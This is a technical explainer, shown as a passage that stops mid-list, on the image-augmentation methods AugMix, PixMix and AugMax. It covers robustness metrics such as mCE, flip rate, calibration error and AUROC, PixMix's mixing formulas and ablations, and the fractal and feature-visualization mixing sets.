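# PixMix and AugMax: mixing training images with fractals and with adversarially chosen weights

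## What these methods try to improve and how it is measured

PixMix and AugMax are methods for training image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes such as "dog" or "truck". Both are forms of data augmentation, which alters the training pictures but keeps their labels, so that the classifier learns from more varied pictures. Both build on an earlier method, AugMix, and share its aims. Pictures in real use are often worse than the training photographs, and engineers want a classifier that stays accurate on them, makes stable predictions, has confidence levels that match its accuracy, and detects pictures that belong to none of its classes.

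### Why clean accuracy does not carry over

Image classifiers trained in the ordinary way often fail on corrupted images. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites an error rate of 22% for modern classifiers on the standard test photographs of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled images in 1,000 classes. The error rate is 64% on copies of those photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects or similar corruptions.

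According to Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, the simplest explanation for why classifiers are not robust is that ordinary training does not encourage robustness. Any pattern that correlates with the label lowers the training error, even if noise or fog easily destroys it. To see how accurate a classifier can be using such patterns, they trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on images reduced to either low frequencies (broad patches of colour) or high frequencies (fine detail). Accuracy was above 30% on low-frequency images that looked like globs of colour, and reached 50% on high-frequency detail that people can hardly see. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

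That experiment shows that fragile cues are enough for good accuracy, but not that normal classifiers depend on them. Yin and colleagues found some evidence that they do by adding noise at one frequency at a time. A normally trained classifier was highly sensitive to the noise at all but the lowest frequencies.

Training a network on noisy pictures helps it handle that kind of noise. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a separate network on each of several distortions. Each network far outperformed human observers on its own distortion, but the skill did not transfer to others. For example, salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to a person, yet a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other. Training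 on every distortion except one type of noise did not solve this. Accuracy on the missing noise stayed at 11 to 14%, compared with about 6% for chance and above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

Training on one corruption can lower accuracy on others. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images improves accuracy on noise and many kinds of blur but lowers it on fog and low contrast. Yin and colleagues attribute this to noise training making the classifier rely more on low-frequency information, which fog and contrast changes mainly corrupt. They found a limit to this explanation when they trained a classifier on additive noise with the same frequency profile as fog. They expected it to handle fog better, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. They also found that AutoAugment, a varied policy of simple image operations found by automated search, improved accuracy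 on nearly all corruptions, which suggested that variety matters more than imitating any particular corruption.

### AugMix step by step

AugMix gets its variety from random draws, with no search. For each training image $x_{\text{orig}}$, at the default settings, the procedure is:

1. Draw three mixing weights $(w_1, w_2, w_3)$ from a Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) distribution. This yields three non-negative numbers that sum to one, with every such triple equally likely.
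2. Build three augmentation chains. For each chain, draw three operations at random from a list that includes rotation, translation and posterizing (reducing the number of colour levels). Then apply only the first, the first two, or all three, with equal probability. The strength of each operation is random too.
3. Add up the results: $x_{\text{aug}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i \, \text{chain}_i(x_{\text{orig}})$.
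4. Draw a number $m$ from a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and blend with the original: $x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\,x_{\text{aug}}$.

Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $m$ is 0.4. The final picture is then 40% original, and the three chains contribute 30%, 18% and 12%. Long chains of operations distort an image until its label no longer fits. Averaging several short chains with the original keeps the picture recognizable and still allows a huge number of possible results. The list of operations leaves out contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out a patch), and it contains no noise or blur, so that the classifier does not train on the test corruptions.

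The JSD loss then works on three versions of each image: the clean one and two independent AugMix results. The classifier outputs a probability for every class, which gives three lists, $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. Let $M = (p_{\text{orig}} + p_1 + p_2)/3$ be their average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$\text{JS}(p_{\text{orig}}; p_1; p_2) = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\text{KL}[p_{\text{orig}} \| M] + \text{KL}[p_1 \| M] + \text{KL}[p_2 \| M]\big),$$

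where $\text{KL}[p \| M] = \sum_c p_c \log (p_c / M_c)$ measures how far a list $p$ lies from $M$. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\, \text{JS}(p_{\text{orig}}; p_1; p_2),$$

with $\mathcal{L}$ the ordinary classification loss, $y$ the true label and $\lambda$ a constant that sets the balance. The label enters only through the clean image. The altered versions contribute by having to agree with it and with each other.

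In a two-class example, suppose the classifier gives (0.9, 0.1) for the clean image and one altered version, but (0.3, 0.7) for the other. The average prediction is (0.7, 0.3), and the KL divergences from it are 0.12, 0.12 and 0.34. Their mean, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0.19. It would be zero if all three predictions were the same, and it cannot exceed log 3, about 1.1, because a sample from one of three distributions cannot carry more information than that about which one it came from. One badly garbled image therefore cannot make the loss arbitrarily large, as it could with a plain KL term.

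To find out which part of AugMix is responsible for its gains, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, with parts of the method removed. They measured its average error on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, corrupted versions of two standard sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes.

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Error on CIFAR-100-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
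| Standard | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| One random chain per image | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| One random chain, with JSD loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Mixing, without JSD loss | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Mixing and JSD loss (full AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

Random variety alone accounts for 9.9 points of the 15.7-point drop in error on CIFAR-10-C, mixing adds another 3.9, and the JSD loss then adds 1.9. On the harder CIFAR-100-C, the JSD loss lowers error by 3.9 points. More mixing doesn't always improve robustness. Applying AugMix on top of Mixup, which averages two different training images and their labels, raised the CIFAR-10-C error from 11.2% to 13.3%. These results come from one architecture on small images, so they support the ranking of the ingredients better than the exact size of each contribution.

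### What PixMix and AugMax change

AugMix appeared in December 2019. In October 2021, *AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) kept AugMix's random chains but replaced the random draws of $w$ and $m$ with a search for the values that maximize the classifier's loss. It also added a normalization layer called DuBIN to handle the resulting wider spread of images. In December 2021, *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) introduced pictures from outside the training set. It adds or multiplies fractals and feature visualizations (pictures optimized to activate a chosen neuron of a trained network) into the training image, and it trains with the ordinary classification loss alone. The PixMix comparisons also run AugMix without its JSD loss, because that loss needs at least three times the memory per batch. Judging by the ablation above, this makes AugMix's results on the CIFAR corruption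 tests two to four points worse.

### Corrupted images and mCE

Most claims for these methods rest on ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
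- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain the CIFAR test images with the same corruptions applied. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on any of the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to represent unforeseen ones. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning, including speckle noise and spatter.

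Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error and its mean are

$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \text{CE}^f_c.$$

Dividing by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012, keeps hard corruptions such as fog, which hides an object more than a change of brightness does, from dominating the average. An ImageNet-C score of 70 therefore means that the classifier's error is 70% of AlexNet's, averaged over corruptions, not that it misclassifies 70% of the images. On the CIFAR sets, mCE is the average error in percent, without the division.

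A classifier can lower its mCE without becoming more robust if it makes fewer mistakes on clean and corrupted images alike. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error from its corruption error before dividing the classifier's result by AlexNet's. A standard ResNet-50, the network used in most of these comparisons, has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but the corruptions reduce its accuracy slightly more.

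Scores from different papers should also be compared carefully. The plain ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9% in all three papers, but its mCE is 76.7 in the benchmark paper, 80.6 in the AugMix paper and 78.2 in the PixMix paper, probably because the training set-ups differ. A method that beats another paper's score by three points may be no better, so it is safer to compare it with the baseline in the same table.

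Several other test sets help check whether a gain on the 15 corruptions extends beyond them. ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar") and its CIFAR counterparts use different corruptions, which helps detect augmentations that score well on the standard ones because they resemble them. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes. ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1 are new collections of ordinary photographs that imitate the original test sets, and ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs that common classifiers get wrong. Papers usually report plain error or accuracy on all of these sets. The PixMix paper adds an adversarial test on CIFAR. It measures error after a 20-step attack has changed each pixel by up to 2/255 of its range in total to cause a mistake.

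ImageNet-C has become a less informative test for models trained on web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found pictures with the same kinds of noise, blur and weather in LAION, a huge collection of web images. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, ImageNet-C is about 40 from LAION, while the six artificial distortions in their own benchmark are about 70 from it. Recent models also have similar scores near the top on ImageNet-C. A high score from a model trained on web images may therefore reflect exposure to similar distortions during training. This problem does not affect the central PixMix and AugMax results, which come from classifiers trained on ImageNet or CIFAR alone.

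### Flip rate

ImageNet-P measures whether the answer stays put when the picture barely changes. Each of its sequences starts from a validation image and runs for more than 30 frames, with one of ten gradual changes such as a slow tilt, a slide by one pixel at a time or a rise in brightness. CIFAR-10-P and CIFAR-100-P do the same for the small images. For a perturbation $p$ with $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames on which the predicted class differs:

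$$\text{FP}^f_p = \frac{1}{m(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big(f(x^{(i)}_j) \neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big).$$

Noise frames have no natural order, so each is compared with the clean first frame. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a ResNet-18 changed its prediction on 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames that differed only by a slight rescaling.

On ImageNet-P, papers divide each flip probability by AlexNet's and average the ratios over the ten perturbations to get the mean flip rate (mFR). A standard ResNet-50 has an mFR of 58.0, so its predictions flip a little over half as often as AlexNet's. On the CIFAR sets, papers again average without dividing by AlexNet's values. The AugMix paper calls this average the mean flip probability, but the PixMix paper labels it mFR, so an "mFR" of 5 on CIFAR can't be compared directly with one of 50 on ImageNet.

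A classifier that always gave the same answer would have a flip probability of zero, so flip probability means little without the clean error. In the AugMix paper, adversarial training, which trains on images altered to fool the network, cut the average flip probability on CIFAR-10-P from 4.3% to 2.2% but raised the clean error from 5.4% to 17.3%.

### Calibration error

A classifier is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right: of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. The RMS calibration error is the root-mean-square gap between the two,

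$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\big[(\mathbb{P}(Y = \hat{Y} \mid C = c) - c)^2\big]},$$

where $C$ is the confidence, $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class and $Y$ the true one. With a finite test set one has to estimate it. Hendrycks and colleagues, in the AugMix paper, sort the $n$ predictions by confidence, cut them into bins $B_1, \dots, B_b$ of 100 predictions each, and compute

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{b} \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\big(\text{acc}(B_i) - \text{conf}(B_i)\big)^2},$$

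with $\text{acc}$ the share of correct answers in the bin and $\text{conf}$ the average confidence. Here is a small example with 300 predictions in three bins:

| Bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.0196 |

The squared gaps average 0.01, so the RMS calibration error is the square root of that, 10%. This is higher than the plain average of the gaps, 8.7%, because squaring gives more weight to the worst bin, which here is the one where the classifier is most confident. Corruption makes this overconfidence much worse. In the AugMix paper, a Wide ResNet with standard training has a calibration error of 6.8% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 27.6% on corrupted ones.

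Good calibration does not imply accuracy. A classifier that guesses at random and reports equal probabilities for all classes is almost perfectly calibrated. The measured calibration error also depends on the choice of bins. Some papers use 15 bins that each cover an equal range of confidence, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from bins that each hold the same number of predictions.

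### AUROC

Anomaly detection starts from a score $s(x)$ that should be high for images outside the training classes. One simple choice is one minus the classifier's highest class probability. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random anomalous image gets a higher score than a random normal one:

$$\text{AUROC} = \mathbb{P}\big(s(x_{\text{anomalous}}) > s(x_{\text{normal}})\big),$$

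with ties counting half. If two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two normal images score 0.5 and 0.1, the anomaly has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. The measure needs no cut-off above which an image counts as anomalous, which is convenient for comparing methods but leaves anyone who deploys a detector with that choice still to make.

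In the PixMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues average AUROC over seven sets of anomalies: Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise (each pixel at one of two extreme values), computer-generated blobs, textures, photographs of house numbers, and two collections of scenes, LSUN and Places69. The first three are synthetic patterns, so a good average can hide a weaker result on ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things.

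## Making a PixMix training image

PixMix mixes one training image with one picture from the mixing set and gives the result the training image's label, so a photograph of a bird mixed with a fractal is still labeled "bird". Hendrycks and colleagues keep the label because fractals and feature visualizations don't belong to any particular class. PixMix doesn't change the network or the loss, so it can be added to an existing training script as another step in preparing the images.

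### The steps in order

The pipeline has one main setting, $k$, the largest allowed number of mixing rounds. For each training image:

1. Start from the original image or, with probability one half, from an altered copy of it. An altered copy is the original after one randomly chosen operation, such as rotation.
2. Draw the number of rounds from $0, 1, \dots, k$, each equally likely.
3. In each round, choose a partner with equal probability: a new altered copy of the original, or the picture from the mixing set.
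4. Choose additive or multiplicative mixing with equal probability, draw two coefficients, and mix the partner into the current image.

PixMix always makes the altered copies from the original image, not from the partly mixed one, so distortions such as rotation do not build up. Unlike AugMix, it does not blend the original back in at the end, but the original is still present in the result because mixing starts from it and lasts only a few rounds.

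At $k = 4$, the value in all the main experiments, an image goes through two rounds on average. One training image in ten reaches the network unaltered, because it skips the first alteration (probability 1/2) and draws zero rounds (probability 1/5). About 61% of the images contain something from the mixing set. An image needs 1.5 simple operations on average, against six in AugMix. *MoireDB* (Matsuo, Hayamizu and colleagues, 2025) gives the maximum as five rounds, but the pseudocode in the PixMix paper allows five different counts, 0 to 4, so the maximum is four.

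*Source code for pytorch_ood.augment.img.pixmix* is a file in PyTorch-OOD, a software library for detecting anomalous inputs. The library's developers took or adapted much of the file from the PixMix repository. A comment in it lists the 13 original simple operations: autocontrast, equalize, posterize, solarize (which inverts bright pixels), rotation, shear and translation in two directions each, and changes of colour, contrast, brightness and sharpness. AugMix leaves out the last four.

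Both training commands in Hendrycks and colleagues' PixMix repository turn on an option called "all-ops". If that option selects the whole list of augmentations, as its name implies, PixMix trains on mild versions of two test corruptions, contrast and brightness. The paper, however, presents the corrupted test sets as a check on classifiers trained with augmentations that don't overlap with them. The direct effect is probably small, because the two corruptions together contribute about half a point of PixMix's 5.2-point lead over AugMix on ImageNet-C.

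### The mixing formulas

Let $x$ be the value of a pixel in the current image and $z$ the value of the same pixel in the partner, with 0 for black and 1 for white. In the PyTorch-OOD code, the additive round computes

$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(2x - 1) + b(2z - 1) + 1\big]$$

and the multiplicative round computes

$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(2x)^a\,(2z)^b.$$

The code applies each formula to every pixel and colour channel, using one pair $(a, b)$ for the whole image, and clips values to the range 0 to 1. A new implementation should clip after every round, because an additive round can leave a negative value, and the next multiplicative round would raise it to a fractional power, which has no real result.

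The first formula rescales pixel values to between −1 and 1, and the second rescales them to between 0 and 2. In both cases a mid-grey partner pixel ($z = 0.5$) contributes nothing, because it becomes 0 in the sum and 1 in the product. Brighter and darker partner pixels shift the result in opposite directions. With $a = b = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the multiplicative round gives the geometric mean of the two pixels, $\sqrt{xz}$, which is why the paper describes this kind of mixing as similar to the geometric mean.

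The coefficients depend on a second setting, $\beta$. Draw two independent numbers $u$ and $v$ from a Beta(1, $\beta$) distribution, which lies between 0 and 1, favours small values and has mean $1/(1+\beta)$. Then, with equal probability, set

$$(a, b) = (1 - u,\; v) \quad\text{or}\quad (a, b) = (1 + u,\; -v).$$

The code draws $1 - u$ directly from Beta($\beta$, 1), which gives the same distribution. The first case pulls the image towards its partner and the second pushes it away. If $u$ and $v$ are equal, the additive formula reduces to $x' = x \pm u(z - x)$, a step of size $u$ towards or away from the partner.

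The code does not quite match the paper, in which Hendrycks and colleagues say the coefficients form conic combinations, not convex ones. Both kinds have non-negative coefficients, which can have any sum in a conic combination but must sum to one in a convex combination, so that the result always lies between the two inputs. The code's combinations are not convex, because $a + b$ averages one but exceeds it half the time. However, $b$ is negative in half of all rounds, so the combinations in those rounds are not conic either.

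The two accounts can be reconciled for additive rounds. On a scale from −1 to 1, subtracting a picture is the same as adding its photographic negative, so the combination is conic in the image and the negative. In multiplicative rounds, a negative exponent means dividing by the partner, which behaves quite differently in dark areas. If PyTorch-OOD's developers copied these lines unchanged, someone who rebuilds PixMix from the word "conic" alone would miss half of the mixing. The paper does not compare the two versions, so it is unclear how much difference that would make.

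### One pixel through two rounds

Suppose a pixel has value 0.6 in the original image, the first step leaves the image unaltered, and the pipeline draws two rounds.

The first round is additive, and the partner is a fractal with value 0.9 at this position. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.3$,

$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8 + 1\big] = 0.70.$$

The fractal has brightened the pixel. The second round is multiplicative, and the partner is a rotated copy of the original with value 0.3 at this position. With $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.2$,

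$$x'' = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.4^{0.7} \times 0.6^{0.2} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.266 \times 0.903 = 0.57.$$

The two rounds almost cancel out at this pixel, but neighbouring pixels are mixed with different values from the fractal and the rotated copy, so a new texture appears on top of the bird.

Different kinds of round treat the same pixel very differently. The table shows the result of a single round on a pixel of 0.6, for partner pixels from bright to black:

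| Round | Partner 0.9 | Partner 0.5 | Partner 0.05 | Partner 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.3$ | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Additive, $a = 1.2$, $b = -0.3$ | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Multiplicative, $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.3$ | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Multiplicative, $a = 1.2$, $b = -0.3$ | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Additive rounds change the pixel by a limited amount whatever the partner contains. Multiplicative rounds also have a limited effect where the partner is bright, but they change the pixel much more where it is dark. The two values of 1.00 were clipped, because dividing by a very dark pixel gives a number far above the allowed range. A fractal's pure black background can therefore erase the parts of the photograph it covers, turning them black in one kind of multiplicative round and white in the other.

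### Settings and how much they matter

Hendrycks and colleagues use $k = 4$ throughout, with $\beta = 3$ on CIFAR and $\beta = 4$ on ImageNet. A larger $\beta$ makes the mixing weaker because the average size of $u$ and $v$ is 1/4 at $\beta = 3$ and 1/5 at $\beta = 4$. On CIFAR they train a Wide ResNet from scratch for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), starting from a learning rate of 0.1. On ImageNet they fine-tune a conventionally pretrained ResNet-50 with PixMix for 90 epochs, starting from a learning rate of 0.01.

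They also trained on CIFAR-100 with nine combinations of the two settings. Each cell gives the mCE on CIFAR-100-C, with the clean error in brackets:

| | $k = 2$ | $k = 3$ | $k = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 5$ | 31.6 (20.2) | 31.1 (20.0) | 30.8 (20.1) |
| $\beta = 4$ | 31.3 (19.7) | 30.9 (20.3) | 30.7 (20.1) |
| $\beta = 3$ | 31.2 (20.3) | 30.7 (20.2) | 30.5 (20.3) |

Across the whole grid, mCE ranges from 30.5 to 31.6, compared with 50.0 for standard training, so any of these settings gives nearly all of the gain. Repeated training runs differ by not much less than this 1.1-point range. In *IPMix*, Huang, Bao and colleagues (2023) trained the same type of network with PixMix on three random seeds and obtained an mCE of 31.1 (standard deviation 0.19), 0.6 points above the original result.

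Single differences in the grid are therefore weak evidence, but more rounds lower the mCE in every row, and stronger mixing lowers it in every column. The best result uses the most rounds and the strongest mixing in the grid, so the experiment does not show where the improvement stops. Any further search should use the four extra tuning corruptions, not the 15 test corruptions.

PyTorch-OOD implements a slightly different version of PixMix. Its default settings are $k = 4$ and $\beta = 3$, but it includes only five of the 13 operations: equalize, autocontrast, posterize, rotate and solarize. Its default normalization uses a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, which subtracts 1 from every pixel value. Users should replace these with the values their network expects.

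### Which parts of the pipeline matter

To measure how much each kind of partner contributes, Hendrycks and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with parts of the pipeline changed. In the table, calibration error is the RMS calibration error on CIFAR-100-C, and adversarial error is the error under the 20-step attack. All numbers are percentages, and lower is better.

| Training | Clean error | mCE | Calibration error | Adversarial error |
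|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 31.2 | 96.8 |
| Altered copies only | 19.9 | 34.1 | 15.5 | 96.7 |
| Mixing-set pictures only | 20.6 | 31.1 | 6.0 | 94.2 |
| Both (PixMix) | 20.3 | 30.5 | 8.1 | 92.9 |
| Visualizations computed during training | 21.1 | 31.4 | 12.7 | 90.6 |
| CutMix only | 20.3 | 51.5 | 29.3 | 97.0 |
| PixMix and CutMix | 19.9 | 30.9 | 6.0 | 93.1 |

Mixing an image only with altered copies of itself, without pictures from the mixing set, lowers the mCE on corrupted images from 50.0 to 34.1. That is 15.9 of the 19.5 points that full PixMix gains, and slightly better than the 35.4 that AugMix reaches in the same paper without its JSD loss. Removing the mixing set does more harm to calibration, where the error nearly doubles from 8.1% to 15.5%, and to the adversarial test, where the benefit over standard training disappears. Hendrycks and colleagues write that removing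 it severely harms all the safety measures, which is fair for these two but less so for corrupted images.

Using only mixing-set pictures works better than using only altered copies on every measure except clean error. It almost matches full PixMix on corruptions and has a lower calibration error, 6.0% against 8.1%. Full PixMix's mCE is 0.6 points lower, but that difference is no bigger than the gap between the original result and the rerun by Huang and colleagues. A better reason to include altered copies is that they also lower the flip rate, from 6.2% to 5.7%, and the adversarial error. A user who cares most about calibration could reasonably leave the altered copies out.

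The version with visualizations computed during training mixes in pictures optimized to activate neurons of the current network, instead of a collection prepared in advance from other networks. It has the lowest adversarial error of all, perhaps because such pictures exploit the network's current sensitivities, much as an attack does. However, it has a higher clean error than PixMix and worse calibration. The missing fractals explain only some of the calibration loss, since a fixed set of visualizations alone has a calibration error of 9.9%, compared with 12.7% for this version. Recomputing the pictures at every training step is also much slower, so the fixed set is the better choice for most purposes.

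CutMix replaces a patch of one training image with a patch from another and divides the label between the two classes in proportion to their areas. Used alone, it gives slightly worse corruption robustness than standard training, with an mCE of 51.5. Adding it to PixMix lowers the calibration error from 8.1% to 6.0% on corrupted images and from 7.0% to 4.4% on clean images. The clean error falls by 0.4 points, and the error on CIFAR-100-C̄, the set with different corruptions, falls from 36.7% to 35.5%. The mCE rises by 0.4 points, and the other measures barely change.

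These differences are small and come from one network on one dataset, so they show that the two methods are compatible and suggest a modest benefit for calibration. Combining the methods loses one of PixMix's simplifications, because the labels no longer come from the original images alone.

### When mixing is too strong

If mixing goes too far, the picture no longer matches its label, and the classifier learns from a wrong example. Naveed, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Survey*, warn that extreme changes can make the label irrelevant or noisy for the model. PixMix never has to divide a label between two images, and in that sense they are right to list it among the methods with "no possibility of label misallocation". But the object can still be hidden, as the black columns of the pixel example show. About four in ten training images go through at least one multiplicative round with their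 mixing picture, and if that picture has large black areas, they lose the corresponding parts of the photograph.

Methods that combine two training images can also suffer from manifold intrusion, which *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) describes as a mixed image matching a class other than those of its two source images. For example, a blend of two digits could look like a third digit. PixMix is much less exposed to this problem because fractals belong to none of the classes, but a mixing set that contained recognizable objects would bring the risk back.

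Huang and colleagues show what happens when strong augmentations accumulate. On CIFAR-100 they added three methods one after another:

| Training | Clean error | mCE | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 14.6 |
| Mixup | 20.5 | 45.9 | 10.5 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 20.2 | 46.1 | 22.7 |
| Mixup, CutMix and AugMix | 23.4 | 50.1 | 25.6 |

With all three, the classifier is worse on clean images and less well calibrated than with standard training, and it is no better on corrupted images, although AugMix alone lowers the mCE to about 33 in their experiments. They suggest that the excessive changes make the images hard to identify, and that combining several label-mixing methods makes manifold intrusion more likely. Their experiment does not separate these two explanations, but it does show why the good result for PixMix with CutMix does not justify adding further methods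 without checking them.

The arrangement of the operations may matter as well as their strength. Huang and colleagues' own method, IPMix, also mixes fractals into images, and they compared different arrangements of its steps on a ResNeXt-29, another convolutional network. Applying all the steps in sequence gave an mCE of 27.4 and a calibration error of 13.5%. Applying them in separate chains and averaging the results gave a slightly higher mCE of 28.1 but a calibration error of only 3.8%. PixMix also applies its rounds in sequence, so averaging might improve its calibration too, but this comparison used a different set of operations and did not test PixMix directly.

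Two more recent methods add fractals only to salient patches, the regions that matter most for recognizing the object. *S2-FracMix* (2026) blends the fractal $F$ with the patch $P$ using a convex combination, $\lambda F + (1 - \lambda)P$. *InstructMixup* (2026) restricts fractals to these patches so that their texture does not overwhelm the structure that identifies the class.

PixMix's default settings don't appear to be too strong in its CIFAR-100 experiments. The clean error stays between 19.7% and 20.3% across the nine settings, below the 21.3% of standard training, and the mCE is still falling at the strongest setting. The risk of mixing too strongly is greater for images whose classes differ in fine texture or small details, such as medical scans or species of insects, because a fractal can hide those features. A simple check is to look at a few dozen mixed images before training. If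 a person who knows the classes can't identify many of the images, it makes sense to raise $\beta$ or lower $k$, and the grid suggests that this would increase mCE by only about a point.

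## Choosing the pictures to mix in

PixMix's advantage against adversarial attacks and much of its calibration gain depend on the mixing set. Later researchers have tried pictures that are easier to obtain than the ones Hendrycks and colleagues used, or changed where in the photograph the pictures go.

### How a program draws a fractal

A fractal is a shape with detail at every scale, often because it consists of smaller copies of itself. One common way to draw one is an iterated function system, a short list of rules that each shrink the plane and move it, sometimes with a rotation. Three rules are enough for a shape called the Sierpinski triangle:

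$$f_1(x,y) = \left(\tfrac{x}{2}, \tfrac{y}{2}\right), \quad f_2(x,y) = \left(\tfrac{x}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{y}{2}\right), \quad f_3(x,y) = \left(\tfrac{x}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}, \tfrac{y}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

A program starts from any point, picks a rule at random, applies it, plots the new point and repeats this many thousands of times. From (0.2, 0.4), for example, $f_2$ leads to (0.6, 0.2), $f_3$ to (0.55, 0.6), and $f_1$ to (0.275, 0.3). Every rule at least halves the distance between the point and the final shape, so after a few steps the points are practically on it. They fill in a triangle that consists of three half-size copies of itself around an empty middle. The shape is always the same, even though the rules are picked at random. Other coefficients give ferns, spirals or trees.

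A shape made of $N$ copies of itself, each shrunk by a factor $s$, has fractal dimension $\log N / \log s$. For the Sierpinski triangle, the dimension is $\log 3 / \log 2 \approx 1.58$, between that of a line (1) and a filled area (2).

Colourful fractals often come from a different technique, the escape-time algorithm. It treats each pixel as a complex number $c$, starts from $z = 0$ and repeatedly replaces $z$ with $z^2 + c$. For $c = 1$ the sequence 0, 1, 2, 5, 26 grows without limit, while for $c = -1$ it alternates between 0 and −1 forever. The pixel's colour shows how quickly the sequence escapes. In the "orbit trap" version, the colour shows how close the sequence came to a chosen shape, such as a circle. Huang and colleagues used orbit traps to make the fractals for IPMix because they wanted more complex and varied pictures than earlier researchers had made with iterated function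 systems.

### How to make a feature visualization

A neuron in a trained network outputs a number, its activation $a(x)$, for every input picture $x$. Ordinary training changes the network's weights. To make a feature visualization, a program keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture. It usually starts from random noise, computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the activation, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it:

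$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x\, a(x),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After many steps the picture activates the neuron strongly. Without further restrictions, the result tends to look like fine static. Programs therefore shift, rotate or rescale the picture slightly between steps, or penalize abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours patterns that survive such changes. Neurons in early layers typically produce stripes, colour contrasts and textures, and later layers produce things like eyes or wheels.

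### The original mixing set

Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 14,230 fractals from hand-picked collections on DeviantArt, a website where artists publish their work. They considered generating equally diverse fractals a substantial research project. They added 4,700 feature visualizations of the initial layers of several convolutional networks, taken from the online collection OpenAI Microscope. According to Matsuo and colleagues, these networks include AlexNet, VGGNet and ResNet, mostly pretrained on ImageNet.

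Visualizations of early layers work well because they rarely contain a recognizable object that could conflict with the photograph's label. Fractals make up three quarters of the 18,930 pictures. If the training code draws from the pictures uniformly, it mixes in three fractals for every visualization on average.

### The argument for structural complexity

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that earlier augmentations made images different, for example by shifting them, or more random, for example by adding noise, but not more complex. Pure noise has the greatest possible descriptive complexity, because describing it exactly requires listing every pixel. But it has very little structural complexity, which is the degree of organization in a picture. Fractals and feature visualizations contain contours and junctions that are unlikely to arise by chance, and people may use such features to recognize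 natural scenes. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expected a classifier to gain more from these pictures than from noise. They chose fractals because fractal dimension is a popular definition of structural complexity.

That definition does not separate organized pictures from noise very well. Plotting a picture's brightness as height turns pure noise into a surface with a dimension close to 3, the highest possible value. Hendrycks and colleagues also report no complexity measurements for their pictures, so the argument depends on how well different mixing sets work in practice.

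They compared eight mixing sets on CIFAR-100, keeping the rest of the pipeline the same. Four of the alternatives are synthetic:

- Dead Leaves: overlapping squares at random positions
- Spectrum, colour and wavelet: random pictures with some of the statistics of natural photographs
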